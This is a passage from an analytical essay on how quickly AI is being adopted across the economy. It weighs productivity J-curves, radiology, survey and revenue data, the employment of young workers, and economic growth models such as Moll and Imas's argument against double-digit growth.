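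When the work is finished, all 100 employees return to production and make 130 units. Measured productivity jumps by 44%, from 90 to 130, although the real improvement over the old way of working is 30%. On a chart, productivity dips and then rises steeply, roughly in the shape of a J. When Brynjolfsson and his co-authors corrected US figures for hidden investment connected with computers and software, productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official level.

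Optimists can use the J-curve to explain weak productivity figures as investment in later gains. But a firm that wasted its money on AI would show the same dip, so we can't distinguish the two cases without seeing whether productivity later rises.

### A remote employee

One reply optimists give to the electricity example is that AI, unlike an electric motor, can do much of the redesign itself. OpenAI now sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, where they help use a model to advise farmers on pesticide use. A more capable AI might do those engineers' work and connect itself to a customer's databases.

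Google reported in May 2026 that, in a test, a team of its AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues pointed out that the prompt was many thousands of lines long, and that Google hadn't released the prompt, the code or the logs. If Google's account is right, the software for an integration project may soon be very cheap. But somebody still has to know what thousands of lines of instructions should contain, and in a firm that means settling what each department needs and who makes the final decision.

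Narayanan similarly divides software engineers' work into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and taking responsibility for delivering and maintaining it. He estimates that writing and debugging made up about a third of the work before AI. If so, by Amdahl's law, even instant coding would make engineers only 1.5 times as fast.

The other reply is that firms might not need to redesign anything. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicted that AI would become a "drop-in remote worker". A company would give it an email account, the usual software and a manager, as it would for a new remote employee. He expected earlier models to need a lot of tedious integration work, which he thought many firms wouldn't finish before the drop-in worker became available. The economic effect would then come suddenly, because the more capable AI would also be easier to use.

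Narayanan argues that factory owners tried using electricity as a drop-in replacement for steam, and it failed. His comparison fits today's AI tools fairly well, but it fits badly with an AI that could fully replace a remote worker. Swapping a steam engine for a motor saved part of the cost of power, which was a small share of most factories' spending. An employer who replaced an employee with an equally good and much cheaper AI would save most of a salary without changing anything else. Redesigning work around the AI might bring far larger gains later, but the firm would have a strong reason to adopt it at once.

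The reply depends on the AI remote worker existing. Such a worker must ask for help at the right moment, take responsibility for a whole job and learn a firm's habits over months, which Patel thinks current models can't do. If a company builds a model that can, much of the delay caused by unwritten knowledge and the redesign of work could disappear together for ordinary office jobs.

An AI that could do any remote job perfectly would still be unable to do many other jobs. Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in *How Many Jobs Can Be Done at Home?* (2020) that people could do 37% of American jobs entirely from home, and that these jobs paid 46% of all wages. Such an AI could therefore compete for nearly half of the wage bill, but it could not by itself replace a plumber, a nurse or a cook. Some of the remote jobs also require a licence.

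### People who lose, and firms that start afresh

Workers and managers who expect to lose from a technology have reason to delay it. In October 2024, about 45,000 American dockworkers closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days, partly over automation. Their union won a 62% pay rise over six years and kept limits on automated equipment. Office workers can seldom stop trade this way, but a department head can keep a trial small or insist that a person approve every decision. Professional bodies can also lobby to reserve work for their members.

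Optimists answer that new firms can start without the old staff, buildings or habits and take customers from firms that are slow to adopt AI. Some evidence suggests that younger firms have an advantage. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), Kristina McElheran and colleagues found that manufacturers who adopted AI tended to become less productive at first, and that the losses were largest at older firms. Their data end in 2021, so they cover industrial prediction and inspection systems rather than today's agents.

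Firms already differ widely in how they use AI, even in software. *Agentic Engineering Weekly for October 2–10, 2026* (Van Eyck, 2026) reports that AI agents at the most advanced companies now propose more code changes than people do, while the median company spends twelve dollars per AI seat. This gap gives the leading companies a chance to undercut the rest.

New competitors can take decades to transform an industry. Amazon sold its first book in 1995, and it had most of the advantages that optimists expect AI firms to have, including being built around software and having no shops to close. Nearly thirty years later, online sales made up about 16% of American retail. Much of the rest was petrol, cars, groceries and other things that are awkward to send by post. An AI law firm might grow much faster because it has no goods to deliver. But a new hospital must first obtain licences, a building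 and doctors, and a new port needs a suitable site on the coast.

### Radiology

Radiology is a test case for most of these arguments. In 2016 Hinton told an audience in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that AI would read scans better within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Ten years have now passed. Prospect reports that he has since withdrawn the forecast, and that the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital group, uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology. The clinic employs 55% more radiologists than it did in 2016.

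One successful hospital group may simply have grown, but the number of radiologists is also projected to rise nationally. The Harvey L. Neiman Health Policy Institute counted 37,482 radiologists who treated Medicare patients in 2023 and projected 47,119 by 2055, even if hospitals add no training places. Regulators have not kept AI out of radiology. By mid-2025 the American Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 900 AI devices for the field, about three-quarters of all the AI devices on its list.

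Most radiology AI tools answer a narrow question, such as whether a head scan shows bleeding. A radiologist still has to look for everything else, compare the scan with earlier ones and decide what it means for the patient. Reading images is also only part of the job. In a study published in 2013, researchers followed radiologists at three Vancouver hospitals and found that they spent about 36% of their time interpreting images. They also advised other doctors, supervised scans and taught. If AI did all the reading instantly, each radiologist could do about 1.6 times as much work, and cheaper, faster scans would lead doctors to order more.

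AI can save a lot of reading where the task is uniform. A Swedish trial called MASAI randomly assigned more than 100,000 women in a breast-screening programme to screening with or without AI. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram, but in the AI group, software picked out the low-risk scans for only one to read. Radiologists in that group made 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers than those in the other group, though a person still read every scan.

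Radiology therefore supports Narayanan and Kapoor's timetable for the tools hospitals have had so far, but it is weaker evidence about a model that could read any scan and discuss it with the surgeon. Narayanan compares radiologists with bank tellers, whose numbers grew after cash machines took over part of their job, because banks could afford more branches. But American teller jobs fell sharply after about 2010, when customers began to bank on their phones and most no longer had a reason to visit a branch. The number of radiologists could also grow and then fall.

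The remote employee reply should be unusually strong for radiology, because scans are digital and many radiologists already read them from home. A hospital could send the same files to an AI without rebuilding anything, but it can't let the AI sign the report. The law requires a licensed doctor, insurers pay for a doctor's interpretation, and patients can sue the doctor who gets it wrong. In regulated office work generally, an AI good enough to work as a remote employee would remove the technical and organisational delays but not the legal ones.

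### Whether much stronger AI would remove the obstacles

Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, answered Narayanan and Kapoor in July 2025 in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, written with the AI Futures Project. He argued that AI was already spreading unusually fast, including among doctors and other professionals who hadn't waited for their institutions to approve it. His larger complaint was that Narayanan and Kapoor hardly discussed recursive self-improvement. If AI takes over AI research, the systems that reach hospitals and factories a few years later could be far more capable than those meeting resistance there now.

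Narayanan and Kapoor replied that self-improvement doesn't remove obstacles outside the AI. Narayanan's example is medicine, where clinical trials often need thousands of patients and take 10 to 15 years. Even a model that can design a drug in an afternoon can't shorten the wait for patients to fall ill or recover.

Clinical trials require waiting, but AI could still increase the share of drugs that succeed. About nine in ten drugs that enter clinical trials fail. If better design reduced that to eight in ten, the same number of trials would produce twice as many medicines, even if no trial finished earlier. Governments can also shorten the process. Moderna settled the design of its Covid vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it that December. Testing and manufacture took up nearly all of those 11 months, but the whole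 process was still much shorter than the usual ten years. Companies overlapped stages they normally run in sequence, and governments paid for doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked.

*AI 2027* assumes that governments would treat AI in general with similar urgency. In its scenario, America and China each fear falling behind the other, so they set up special economic zones where AI systems can direct the building of robot factories without the usual rules. That could happen, and a country that tried it would put pressure on the rest. But the vaccines were a response to an emergency that nearly everyone recognised, whereas voters who fear for their jobs may want their governments to slow AI down.

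Physical work will also take longer to automate because somebody has to make and install the machines, an obstacle that neither smarter AI nor new laws can remove quickly. *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* cites the slow and costly mapping that Waymo does by hand before its cars can serve a new city. Better AI might not need the maps, and theahura notes that investors are putting a lot of money into robots. Still, a company can't build trucks as quickly as it can copy software.

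The United States has about 290 million cars and light trucks, and Americans buy about 16 million new ones a year. Even if every new vehicle were self-driving from tomorrow, replacing the whole fleet would take about 18 years. Passengers would not have to wait that long, because most private cars are parked for about 95% of the day and a taxi that runs around the clock can serve many more people. In physical work, this is the best case for the argument that new firms can speed up adoption, since a taxi company doesn't need anyone to scrap an old car. It would still need factories, charging stations, cleaners and permission from each state where it wanted to operate.

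## What adoption, revenue and employment data show

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, many people should be using AI by now, but few organisations should have rebuilt their work around it. By contrast, Amodei warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and push American unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Aschenbrenner expected the economic effect to arrive suddenly, once a model could replace a remote worker, so weak figures for 2026 are little evidence against his view.

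### What the surveys count

Estimates of AI use in the US range from about 3% to 65%, mainly because the surveys count different things. The most detailed is the Real-Time Population Survey, which questions about 5,000 adults aged 18 to 64 every quarter. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) uses it to measure adoption by occupation and task, and *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports the survey's estimate of working hours. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) gives the Census Bureau's figure for firms. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reports a study of employees by Gallup and two partners. Polls of all adults appear in PPC Land's *65% of Americans now use AI weekly* and in Edelman's analysis for Epoch AI, *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*.

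| Measure | Latest American figure | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adults aged 18 to 64 who use generative AI at all | 62% (May 2026) | Bick and colleagues |
| Adults who use AI weekly | 65% (May 2026) | PPC Land |
| Adults who use AI at least six days a week | 19% (August 2026) | Edelman |
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | 45% (May 2026) | Bick and colleagues |
| Employees who use AI at least weekly | 28% (October 2026) | Chalfant |
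| Firms that use AI | About 18% (end of 2025) | Allen |
| Work hours in which people use generative AI | 6.3% (May 2026) | Nordqvist |
| Work tasks for which most of the people who do them use generative AI | 2.8% (August 2025 to May 2026) | Bick and colleagues |

Although 45% of workers use AI, it plays a part in only 6.3% of working hours. The share of workers is much higher because someone who asks a chatbot to reword one email a week counts as a user, just like a programmer who runs AI agents all day. On average, users work with AI for about 14% of their hours, or five and a half hours of a 40-hour week.

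The figure for firms is low because the Census Bureau counts a corner shop and a supermarket chain as one firm each. Brookings' *How are Americans using AI?* cites an estimate that the 5.4% of firms using AI in early 2024 had about 20% of all employees. Surveys that mostly reach large companies therefore give much higher figures. American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* summarises a four-country survey of nearly 6,000 executives in which 69% of businesses used AI. Employees can also use a chatbot at work when their firm has not adopted one.

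Some differences are harder to explain. In February 2026 one poll put weekly AI use at about 52% of adults, while Pew found in the same month that only 49% used chatbots at all, as Digital Applied's *Pew 2026* (2026) reports. The weekly poll asks about the major chatbots by name, which may remind people of tools they would otherwise forget. People also use AI without knowing it. In a late-2024 Gallup study that Brookings cites, about 99% of Americans used a product with AI features every week, but only 36% realised that such products contained AI. Following one survey over time is safer than comparing the levels in two.

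AI companies' records of conversations measure the share of AI use that goes to each kind of work. Bick and colleagues found that more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations involve editing written material, although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which this is a listed task. Most people who edit do so as part of another job, such as drafting a contract, and the software that sorts the conversations usually can't identify that job. The records also overrepresent occupations that use AI heavily. Computer and mathematical workers account for roughly 30% of Claude's use, according to Anthropic, but only 4% of American employment.

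### Compared with the personal computer and the internet

People have adopted generative AI faster than they adopted the personal computer or the internet. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) measures the adoption of each technology from the release of its first mass-market product. By August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release, 45% of working-age adults used generative AI. An earlier version of the study put adoption at about 20% for both the internet after two years and the personal computer after three. Generative AI has also spread faster than the personal computer at work, but by a narrower margin.

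The comparison is somewhat skewed in AI's favor because ChatGPT was free, whereas a personal computer cost thousands of dollars in the early 1980s, so people rarely bought one unless they meant to use it. The figures also don't measure how quickly people come to depend on AI.

Bick and colleagues found that the average weekly hours people spend using AI for work have stayed flat since November 2024, among those who use it. Total hours have risen mainly because more people use it. That fits the slow side's argument, though the average may hide heavier use by existing users, since new users probably start with light use and pull it down. Edelman found much faster growth in frequent use. The share of adults who use AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August.

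Hours spent with AI are also becoming a worse measure of its use as agents do more work alone. Anthropic found that when people write a blog post or article with Claude in an ordinary chat, the median conversation has 13 exchanges. In Claude Code, its tool for agents, the median session that produces a blog post or article has one human instruction. The Claude Code user spends much less time with AI but hands over more of the work.

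### OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue

Revenue is the best evidence of fast deployment, because customers have to pay for what they use. The companies usually report an annualised figure, which is a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12. From their own statements:

| End of year | OpenAI | Anthropic | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | $2 billion | $0.1 billion | $2.1 billion |
| 2024 | $6 billion | $1 billion | $7 billion |
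| 2025 | Over $20 billion | About $9 billion | About $30 billion |

Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimated that the leading companies' combined revenue, excluding Google, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so combined growth sped up as Anthropic's share of the total rose. Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first quarter of 2026, which would be 81-fold growth if it continued for a year. Todd thought that pace was unsustainable because there aren't enough chips. He was unsure whether Anthropic would keep growing about tenfold a year or slow to OpenAI's pace once it had no more customers to win from its rival.

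Schubert (2026), in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, argues that plausible extrapolations make AI a large share of the economy within a decade, and that anyone who expects otherwise has to explain why growth would slow dramatically. How large a share depends almost entirely on how quickly growth slows. One analysis, which a commenter on his post quotes, found that fast-growing software companies' growth rates fall by a third to a half each time their revenue doubles. Starting from $30 billion at the end of 2025:

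| Assumption | End of 2027 | End of 2029 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue grows tenfold every year | $3 trillion | $300 trillion |
| Revenue grows 4.7-fold every year | $660 billion | $15 trillion |
| Growth starts at 4.7-fold, and the growth rate falls by a third with each doubling | $300 billion | $1 trillion |
| Growth starts at 4.7-fold, and the growth rate falls by half with each doubling | $215 billion | $480 billion |

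World output is about $120 trillion a year, so the first row is impossible without a vastly larger economy. The last two rows describe an enormous industry that would still take less than 1% of world output. Revenue was ahead of every row except the first in the spring, when a commenter put Anthropic's at about $45 billion a year by early May. More recently, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (*Fortune*, 2026) reported that OpenAI's growth was no longer speeding up.

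Another commenter, Yarrow Bouchard, objects that a trend can't be projected without an explanation of what causes it. She thinks the same revenue could come from an investment bubble, or from useful but narrow products that never lead to AGI. Schubert answers the bubble objection fairly well. Investors may be wrong about what a company will be worth in ten years, but customers who use a product every day are less likely to be wrong about whether it helps them.

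Programmers have been among the heaviest buyers of AI, and American software developers together earn roughly $250 billion a year. AI companies could therefore grow a great deal by selling to programmers and their employers around the world. To reach several trillion dollars in revenue, they would need to sell AI that does a large part of other people's jobs. Revenue so far shows strong demand for what AI does well. It would be much better evidence that transformative AI will arrive sooner than expected if most of the growth came from outside software.

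### Large programs rewritten in days or months

In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes how Claude rewrote Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, in another programming language in 11 days with one engineer supervising. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code. Software engineers used to avoid rewriting large programs from scratch, because it could take years and leave customers with new bugs.

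GitHub, the code-hosting company, rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026), one engineer did most of the work with a team behind him. He said the AI cost about $120,000 and estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two. At an assumed $250,000 a year each, a team of five engineers would have cost between $1.25 million and $2.5 million over that time.

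These projects are good evidence against the view that old systems must stay in place because replacing them costs too much. But rewrites suit AI unusually well, because the old program already defines what the new one should do, and engineers can run both and compare the results. Both owners also had an unusual incentive to make the rewrites work, since Anthropic bought Bun in 2025 and GitHub sells Copilot. A hospital could use the same method to replace its records software, but it would still have to move patients' data safely and retrain its staff.

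### Businesses that bought AI and changed little

At the San Francisco Fed's *Productivity and Jobs Task Force Conference* (2026) on 16 November, economists told Federal Reserve chairman Kevin Warsh that firms rather than technology set the pace of AI adoption, and described business use of AI as "wide but shallow", according to Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026). *Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy* (Brown, 2026) reports that technology executives at the same conference described major productivity gains, and that Andreessen warned that regulation could limit AI's economic effect. The two accounts are compatible, because technology companies use AI far more than most firms do.

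Bick and colleagues' data show "wide but shallow" adoption. In four out of five occupations, more than a fifth of workers use generative AI, but the share exceeds 70% in only about one in six. About 81% of computer programmers use it, compared with 14% of janitors and 8% of receptionists and information clerks. Earlier studies predicted that clerical work would be among the most affected, so the low figure for receptionists is a reason not to treat what AI could do as a forecast of what people will use it for.

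Even people in the same job differ widely in how much they use AI. Bick and colleagues found that workers who use AI for one task tend to take it up for others, perhaps because the main effort is in learning to use it at all. If so, workers should use AI for more tasks as they gain experience, even if their employers do nothing.

Many employers have done little beyond buying AI tools. In *AI's anti-change agents*, Peck (2026) reports that one human-resources executive at a private dinner described inheriting a $10 million AI bill with no clear account of what the money had achieved. A workplace consultant told Peck that almost every company has employees who report gains that the company as a whole can't find. Some banks are holding back because they might be liable if an AI agent bought something a customer didn't want. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, Kemp (2026)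 found a similar pattern in a Gallup survey. Frequent AI users spend less time searching and writing, but most report no change in how much they collaborate.

Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, made the strongest claim of this kind when he said in October that AI had delivered "zero financial payoff to corporate America outside of tech". His evidence, according to Peck, was that revenue per worker and profit margins had been flat across the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, excluding the seven technology giants known as the Magnificent Seven.

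Slok's data show that AI has not produced a large, general rise in profits, but they don't show that no companies have benefited. He didn't compare companies that use AI heavily with similar ones that don't, so the average could hide gains at a few companies. Competition can also pass the benefit to customers. If every insurer handles claims more cheaply and cuts its prices, margins and revenue per worker may both stay flat even though the insurers have become more productive. Leaving out seven companies also keeps many smaller software and chip firms in the index, so the data still include technology companies.

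In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) asked American executives how AI had affected productivity. The executives reported gains and expected larger ones, but the measured gains were smaller than the ones they perceived. Executives, like programmers, may therefore overestimate how much AI has helped. Most of the gains seemed to come from new products and higher demand rather than lower costs.

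### Jobs

Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University have the best evidence that AI is reducing employment for some workers. For *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), they used monthly records covering millions of workers from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They compared occupations by how much of the work AI can do, and controlled for firm-wide changes so that a slump at one employer would not look like an effect of AI. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to the others. In their August 2026 paper, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, employment of these young workers was 19% below that of their peers.

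A gap like this can open without layoffs. People leave the 22-to-25 age group after four years, so employment in the group falls quickly when firms hire fewer beginners. If everyone started work at 22 and firms cut their intake by a quarter for three years, employment in the group would fall by about 19% from this alone. The loss hardly appears in layoff figures because it falls on people who were never hired.

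AI may not be the only cause. The decline began in late 2022, when interest rates were rising fast and technology companies were reversing their pandemic hiring. A firm that cut back for those reasons might have stopped hiring junior programmers but kept its accountants, and the study's controls for firm-wide changes would not remove that effect.

Studies in other countries only partly agree. *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total employment. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, 2026).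 Those jobs show how youth hiring would have changed without AI. If hiring fell about as much in them as in exposed jobs, AI can't be the main reason for the decline.

In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked a survey of 25,000 workers in 11 AI-exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. Their *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) found that AI's average effects on both were close to zero, and ruled out average effects larger than a percent or two. Their data end in 2024, before AI agents were very useful.

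*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, describes the effects on American jobs as small and somewhat mixed. The staff completed most of their analysis in June, so it does not cover the autumn's models. Amodei's forecast of the loss of half of all entry-level office jobs runs until 2030, but so far the data show nothing resembling it. Unemployment was still moderate by historical standards in July, according to *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026).

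### Productivity

American productivity has grown faster in recent years. Carollo and colleagues think this is mostly due to causes that predate the spread of generative AI, and that AI has had a small effect on the national figures.

In May 2026 surveyed workers reported that AI saved them time equal to 2.2% of all working hours, up from 1.4% in late 2024. They used AI in 6.3% of hours, so work that took 6.3 hours with AI would have taken about 8.5 without it. If workers had turned all the saved time into extra output, the increase in savings since late 2024 would have added about half a percentage point a year to productivity growth. American productivity usually grows by about 2% a year, and that rate varies by more than half a point from year to year, so an effect of that size is easy to miss. The true effect is probably smaller, because people tend to overestimate the time AI saves and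 may not use all of it to produce more.

Soto and colleagues looked for AI's effect in the industries that use it most. Productivity has grown faster in information, finance and professional services than in construction or transport, but these trends have been fairly consistent since before generative AI existed, so the faster growth alone is not evidence that AI helped.

Since 2025, spending on data centres, computers and software has added noticeably to American GDP growth, although imports of computer equipment have offset much of that contribution. This spending reflects what investors expect from AI, and it can raise GDP before anyone gets more work done with the new data centres. Faster growth therefore doesn't by itself show that businesses have already gained from AI.

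### Results that would count against each side

Weak productivity figures for 2026 don't favour either side. Todd didn't expect AI to affect them yet, and according to the J-curve, they could dip while firms reorganise. Slow adoption wouldn't refute Kokotajlo's forecast for AI research either, because a company could automate that research before hospitals or banks had changed much.

The clearest evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor would be a widening gap in productivity growth between industries more and less exposed to AI. Soto and colleagues name this as one possible sign of broader economic change. The evidence would be more convincing if a gap also opened between heavy and light users of AI in the same industry, since exposed industries differ from the rest in other ways. A timetable of decades would also be hard to defend if AI assisted a quarter of working hours by 2028, with most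 of the increase outside software, or if large employers in regulated industries maintained their output with far fewer office staff.

The argument for early arrival would be weaker if AI companies' revenue stopped doubling each year while their models kept improving, because that would suggest that the models' limitations were no longer what kept customers from buying more. It would also be weaker if the employment gap for young workers closed while AI continued to spread, or if companies that used AI heavily were no more productive than their competitors after several years.

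The best test would be a much stronger model. Fable 5.2 still fails at most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Suppose a later model can complete nearly all of them cheaply and learn a firm's habits over time. If most firms still use it only for emails and searches three years after its release, that would strongly support Narayanan and Kapoor's view. If they hand it whole jobs within a year, the history of electric motors will have been a poor guide to how quickly offices adopt AI.

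## How fast the economy could grow

Some people who expect transformative AI soon also forecast much faster economic growth than the world has ever had. Amodei has said that AI could push growth to about 10–15% a year. Aschenbrenner wrote that it could reach 30% or more within a decade, and Sholto Douglas of Anthropic has advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. If output doubled every year, growth would be 100%. The economists Moll and Imas (2026) quote all three forecasts in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* and argue that even 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years.

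World output grew by about 0.1% a year before 1700, 0.5% from 1700 to 1820 and an average of 2.8% in the twentieth century, according to *Eureka all day long* (2025). Growth has therefore sped up before, though each step took generations. But the economist Jones (2026) points out that American output per person has grown steadily, by about 2% a year for 150 years, even as electricity, semiconductors and the internet came into use (*AI与我们的经济未来*, a Chinese translation of his article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*).

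The US economy grew by 17–19% a year from 1941 to 1943. But it started with millions of people out of work, and much of the extra output was weapons that the government bought.

### From growth rates to levels

Moll and Imas suggest asking how much richer people will be in 15 years and then working out the growth rate that implies. Someone who thinks people will be twice as rich, which sounds like a lot, is forecasting growth of only 4.7% a year.

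| Growth per year | Output after 15 years | Output after 30 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 1.3× | 1.8× |
| 4.7% | 2× | 4× |
| 10% | 4.2× | 17× |
| 16.6% | 10× | 100× |
| 30% | 51× | 2,600× |
| 100% | 33,000× | 1.1 billion× |

American output per person is roughly $90,000 a year, so 15 years of 30% growth would raise it to about $4.6 million. A forecast of 30% growth needn't assume that it lasts that long, and three years of it would multiply output by only about 2.2. Even much lower rates would be remarkable if they lasted. *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* (Harford, 2025) mentions that the investment firm ARK Invest considers 7% plausible, a rate at which the economy doubles about every decade.

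### Why a textbook model allows an explosion

Moll and Imas agree that nothing in standard growth theory rules out these numbers. Economists often describe output with a formula like this:

Y = A K^(1/3) N^(2/3)

Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings and software), N is labour and A is the level of technology. If a country doubles its capital but keeps the same number of workers, output rises by only 26%, because there are too few people to use the new machines. Growth that comes from investment alone therefore fades over time.

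Now suppose that companies can build a machine that does everything a worker does. Investment then adds labour as well as capital. When the total stock of machines doubles, both inputs double, and so does output. Once machines do nearly all the work, output and its growth rate are:

Y = B K

g = sB − d

Here K includes the machines that replace workers. B is the output each dollar of capital produces in a year, and it depends mainly on the price of a machine worker. s is the share of output that people invest, and d is the share of capital that wears out each year. The table uses roughly American figures, with s at 20%, d at 5%, and starting capital worth three years' output. It also assumes that technology stops improving once the machines exist.

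| Price of a machine that does one worker's whole job | Output per dollar of capital (B) | Growth per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $190,000 (about what an American worker produces in a year) | $0.37 | 2% |
| $19,000 | $1.70 | 29% |
| $3,500 | $5.25 | 100% |

If machine workers cost $19,000 each, the economy would grow fast enough to match Aschenbrenner's forecast, and at $3,500 each it would double every year. But growth is sensitive to other assumptions too. With the $19,000 machine, it falls from 29% to 12% if people invest only 10% of output, and to 14% if a fifth of the capital wears out each year, as might happen if much of it were computer chips. A model by the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde also gives very different rates of annual growth, 11.7% or 2.2%, depending on how saving responds to automation, according to EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at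 11.7% or 2.2%*.

These calculations assume that machines can do every job, including plumbing and nursing, but some models produce very fast growth with much less automation. In the model from Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth could exceed 20% a year once AI had automated 30% of economically useful tasks, a result that surprised the researchers who built it. Growth above 30% a year, the usual definition of explosive growth, required automating 50–70% of tasks.

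*Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* describes what happens in a similar model if automation stops partway. If AI can never do more than 20% of tasks, growth peaks at 6%. If the limit is 60%, growth peaks at 23% and stays in double digits for about ten years. It then falls because the tasks that AI can't do slow the rest of the economy. A temporary period of double-digit growth is therefore more plausible than a permanent one.

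### Moll and Imas's five assumptions

Moll and Imas think an explosion in AI's capabilities is already happening, but they argue that double-digit economic growth would need five assumptions to hold at once. They offer growth of 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline, which would be more than twice the usual American rate.

The first assumption is that automation will spread quickly across the whole economy, but hospitals, factories and public bodies are slow to adopt AI. In November, Imas, who has joined Google DeepMind, added that AI agents will have to become good at working together, which most benchmarks don't measure. He expects AI to affect wages before it visibly changes employment.

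Fast growth also requires people to keep spending heavily on what AI automates. If they spend their savings on personal care, live performances or land instead, growth will depend on how fast those improve. Most economists who doubt the growth forecasts rely on some version of this argument, which goes back to the economist William Baumol.

For the economy to grow, someone must also buy the extra output, and firms must expect this when they invest. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, an essay on Imas's blog, describes an imaginary economy that produces only fish and coconuts. Machines take over both kinds of work, so the workers earn nothing. The ten owners want only 10 fish and 10 coconuts each, or 200 items in all. Nobody builds more machines, because the existing ones could produce 10,000.

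The example works because the owners' wants are limited. Real owners might buy new kinds of goods or pay for spacecraft, and a government could tax them and give the money to people who would spend it. Policy could therefore largely solve the problem of weak demand, although it might not do so in time.

The fourth assumption is that AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much economic value. A single disaster would lower output once, and growth could then resume from the lower level. Attacks would reduce annual growth from 15% to 9% only if the damage kept increasing by about 5% of output each year. The fear of attacks could do more harm than the attacks if it stopped banks and power companies from using AI.

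The last assumption is that AI automates research and makes technology improve explosively. Ideas get harder to find. *The limits to explosive growth*, from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, cites an estimate that research effort must double every 13 years to keep growth steady. That is hard for a human workforce but easy for AI researchers whose numbers double every few months, if they have enough computing power and laboratories for their experiments.

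These assumptions are connected. In the textbook model, growth reaches 29% with no further progress in technology, so automated research matters mainly as a way to get cheap machine workers. An AI that could automate research would probably also be better at messy jobs and at defending computers. If each assumption had a 70% chance of being true and they were independent, there would be a 17% chance that all five were true. If they tend to be true together, the chance could be much higher.

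Moll has bet $40,000 against the philosopher William MacAskill's $10,000 that growth will not explode soon. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill wins if American output per person, adjusted for inflation, is at least 15% above its previous peak in any quarter through 2033. The previous peak is the highest level reached at least a year before that quarter, so a recovery from a recession doesn't count. Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen have made the same bet for $25,000 each against Andrew Ho, also at four to one.

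At these odds, MacAskill breaks even on average if the chance of such growth is 20%. He may think the chance is somewhat higher, since $40,000 would matter less in a much richer world, but he has said he would give his winnings to charity and may have other reasons to bet. The threshold is also high enough that Moll would win the bet if growth reached 12% in 2032, even though his published argument would be wrong.

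AI companies have far more money at stake. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition*, worked out what growth would justify their spending on data centres. According to Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming*, the paper puts spending by the five largest companies at about $380 billion in 2025, $755 billion in 2026 and $1.09 trillion in 2027. In the paper's model, investment on this scale implies that average growth will rise from 2% to 7%. The companies may be mistaken, but even their spending implies less growth than Amodei forecasts.

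### Baumol's cost disease and weak links

In the 1960s Baumol pointed out that a string quartet needs as many players and as much time as it did in Beethoven's day. As factories became more productive, they paid higher wages, and orchestras had to pay musicians more to keep them. Concerts therefore became more expensive compared with manufactured goods. Economists call this the cost disease. Activities that improve slowly take a growing share of spending, often from those that improve quickly.

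Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, applied the idea to AI and showed that growth can stay steady even while machines take over nearly all tasks. Coey (2025) gives a simple version with two products, code and housing:

g = s_C g_C + s_H g_H

The growth rate of the whole economy, g, is the average of each product's growth rate, weighted by its share of spending. Suppose AI produces ever more code but no more housing. The price of code falls so fast that its share of spending shrinks toward zero. The growth rate of the whole economy then falls toward zero, even though the amount of code keeps growing rapidly.

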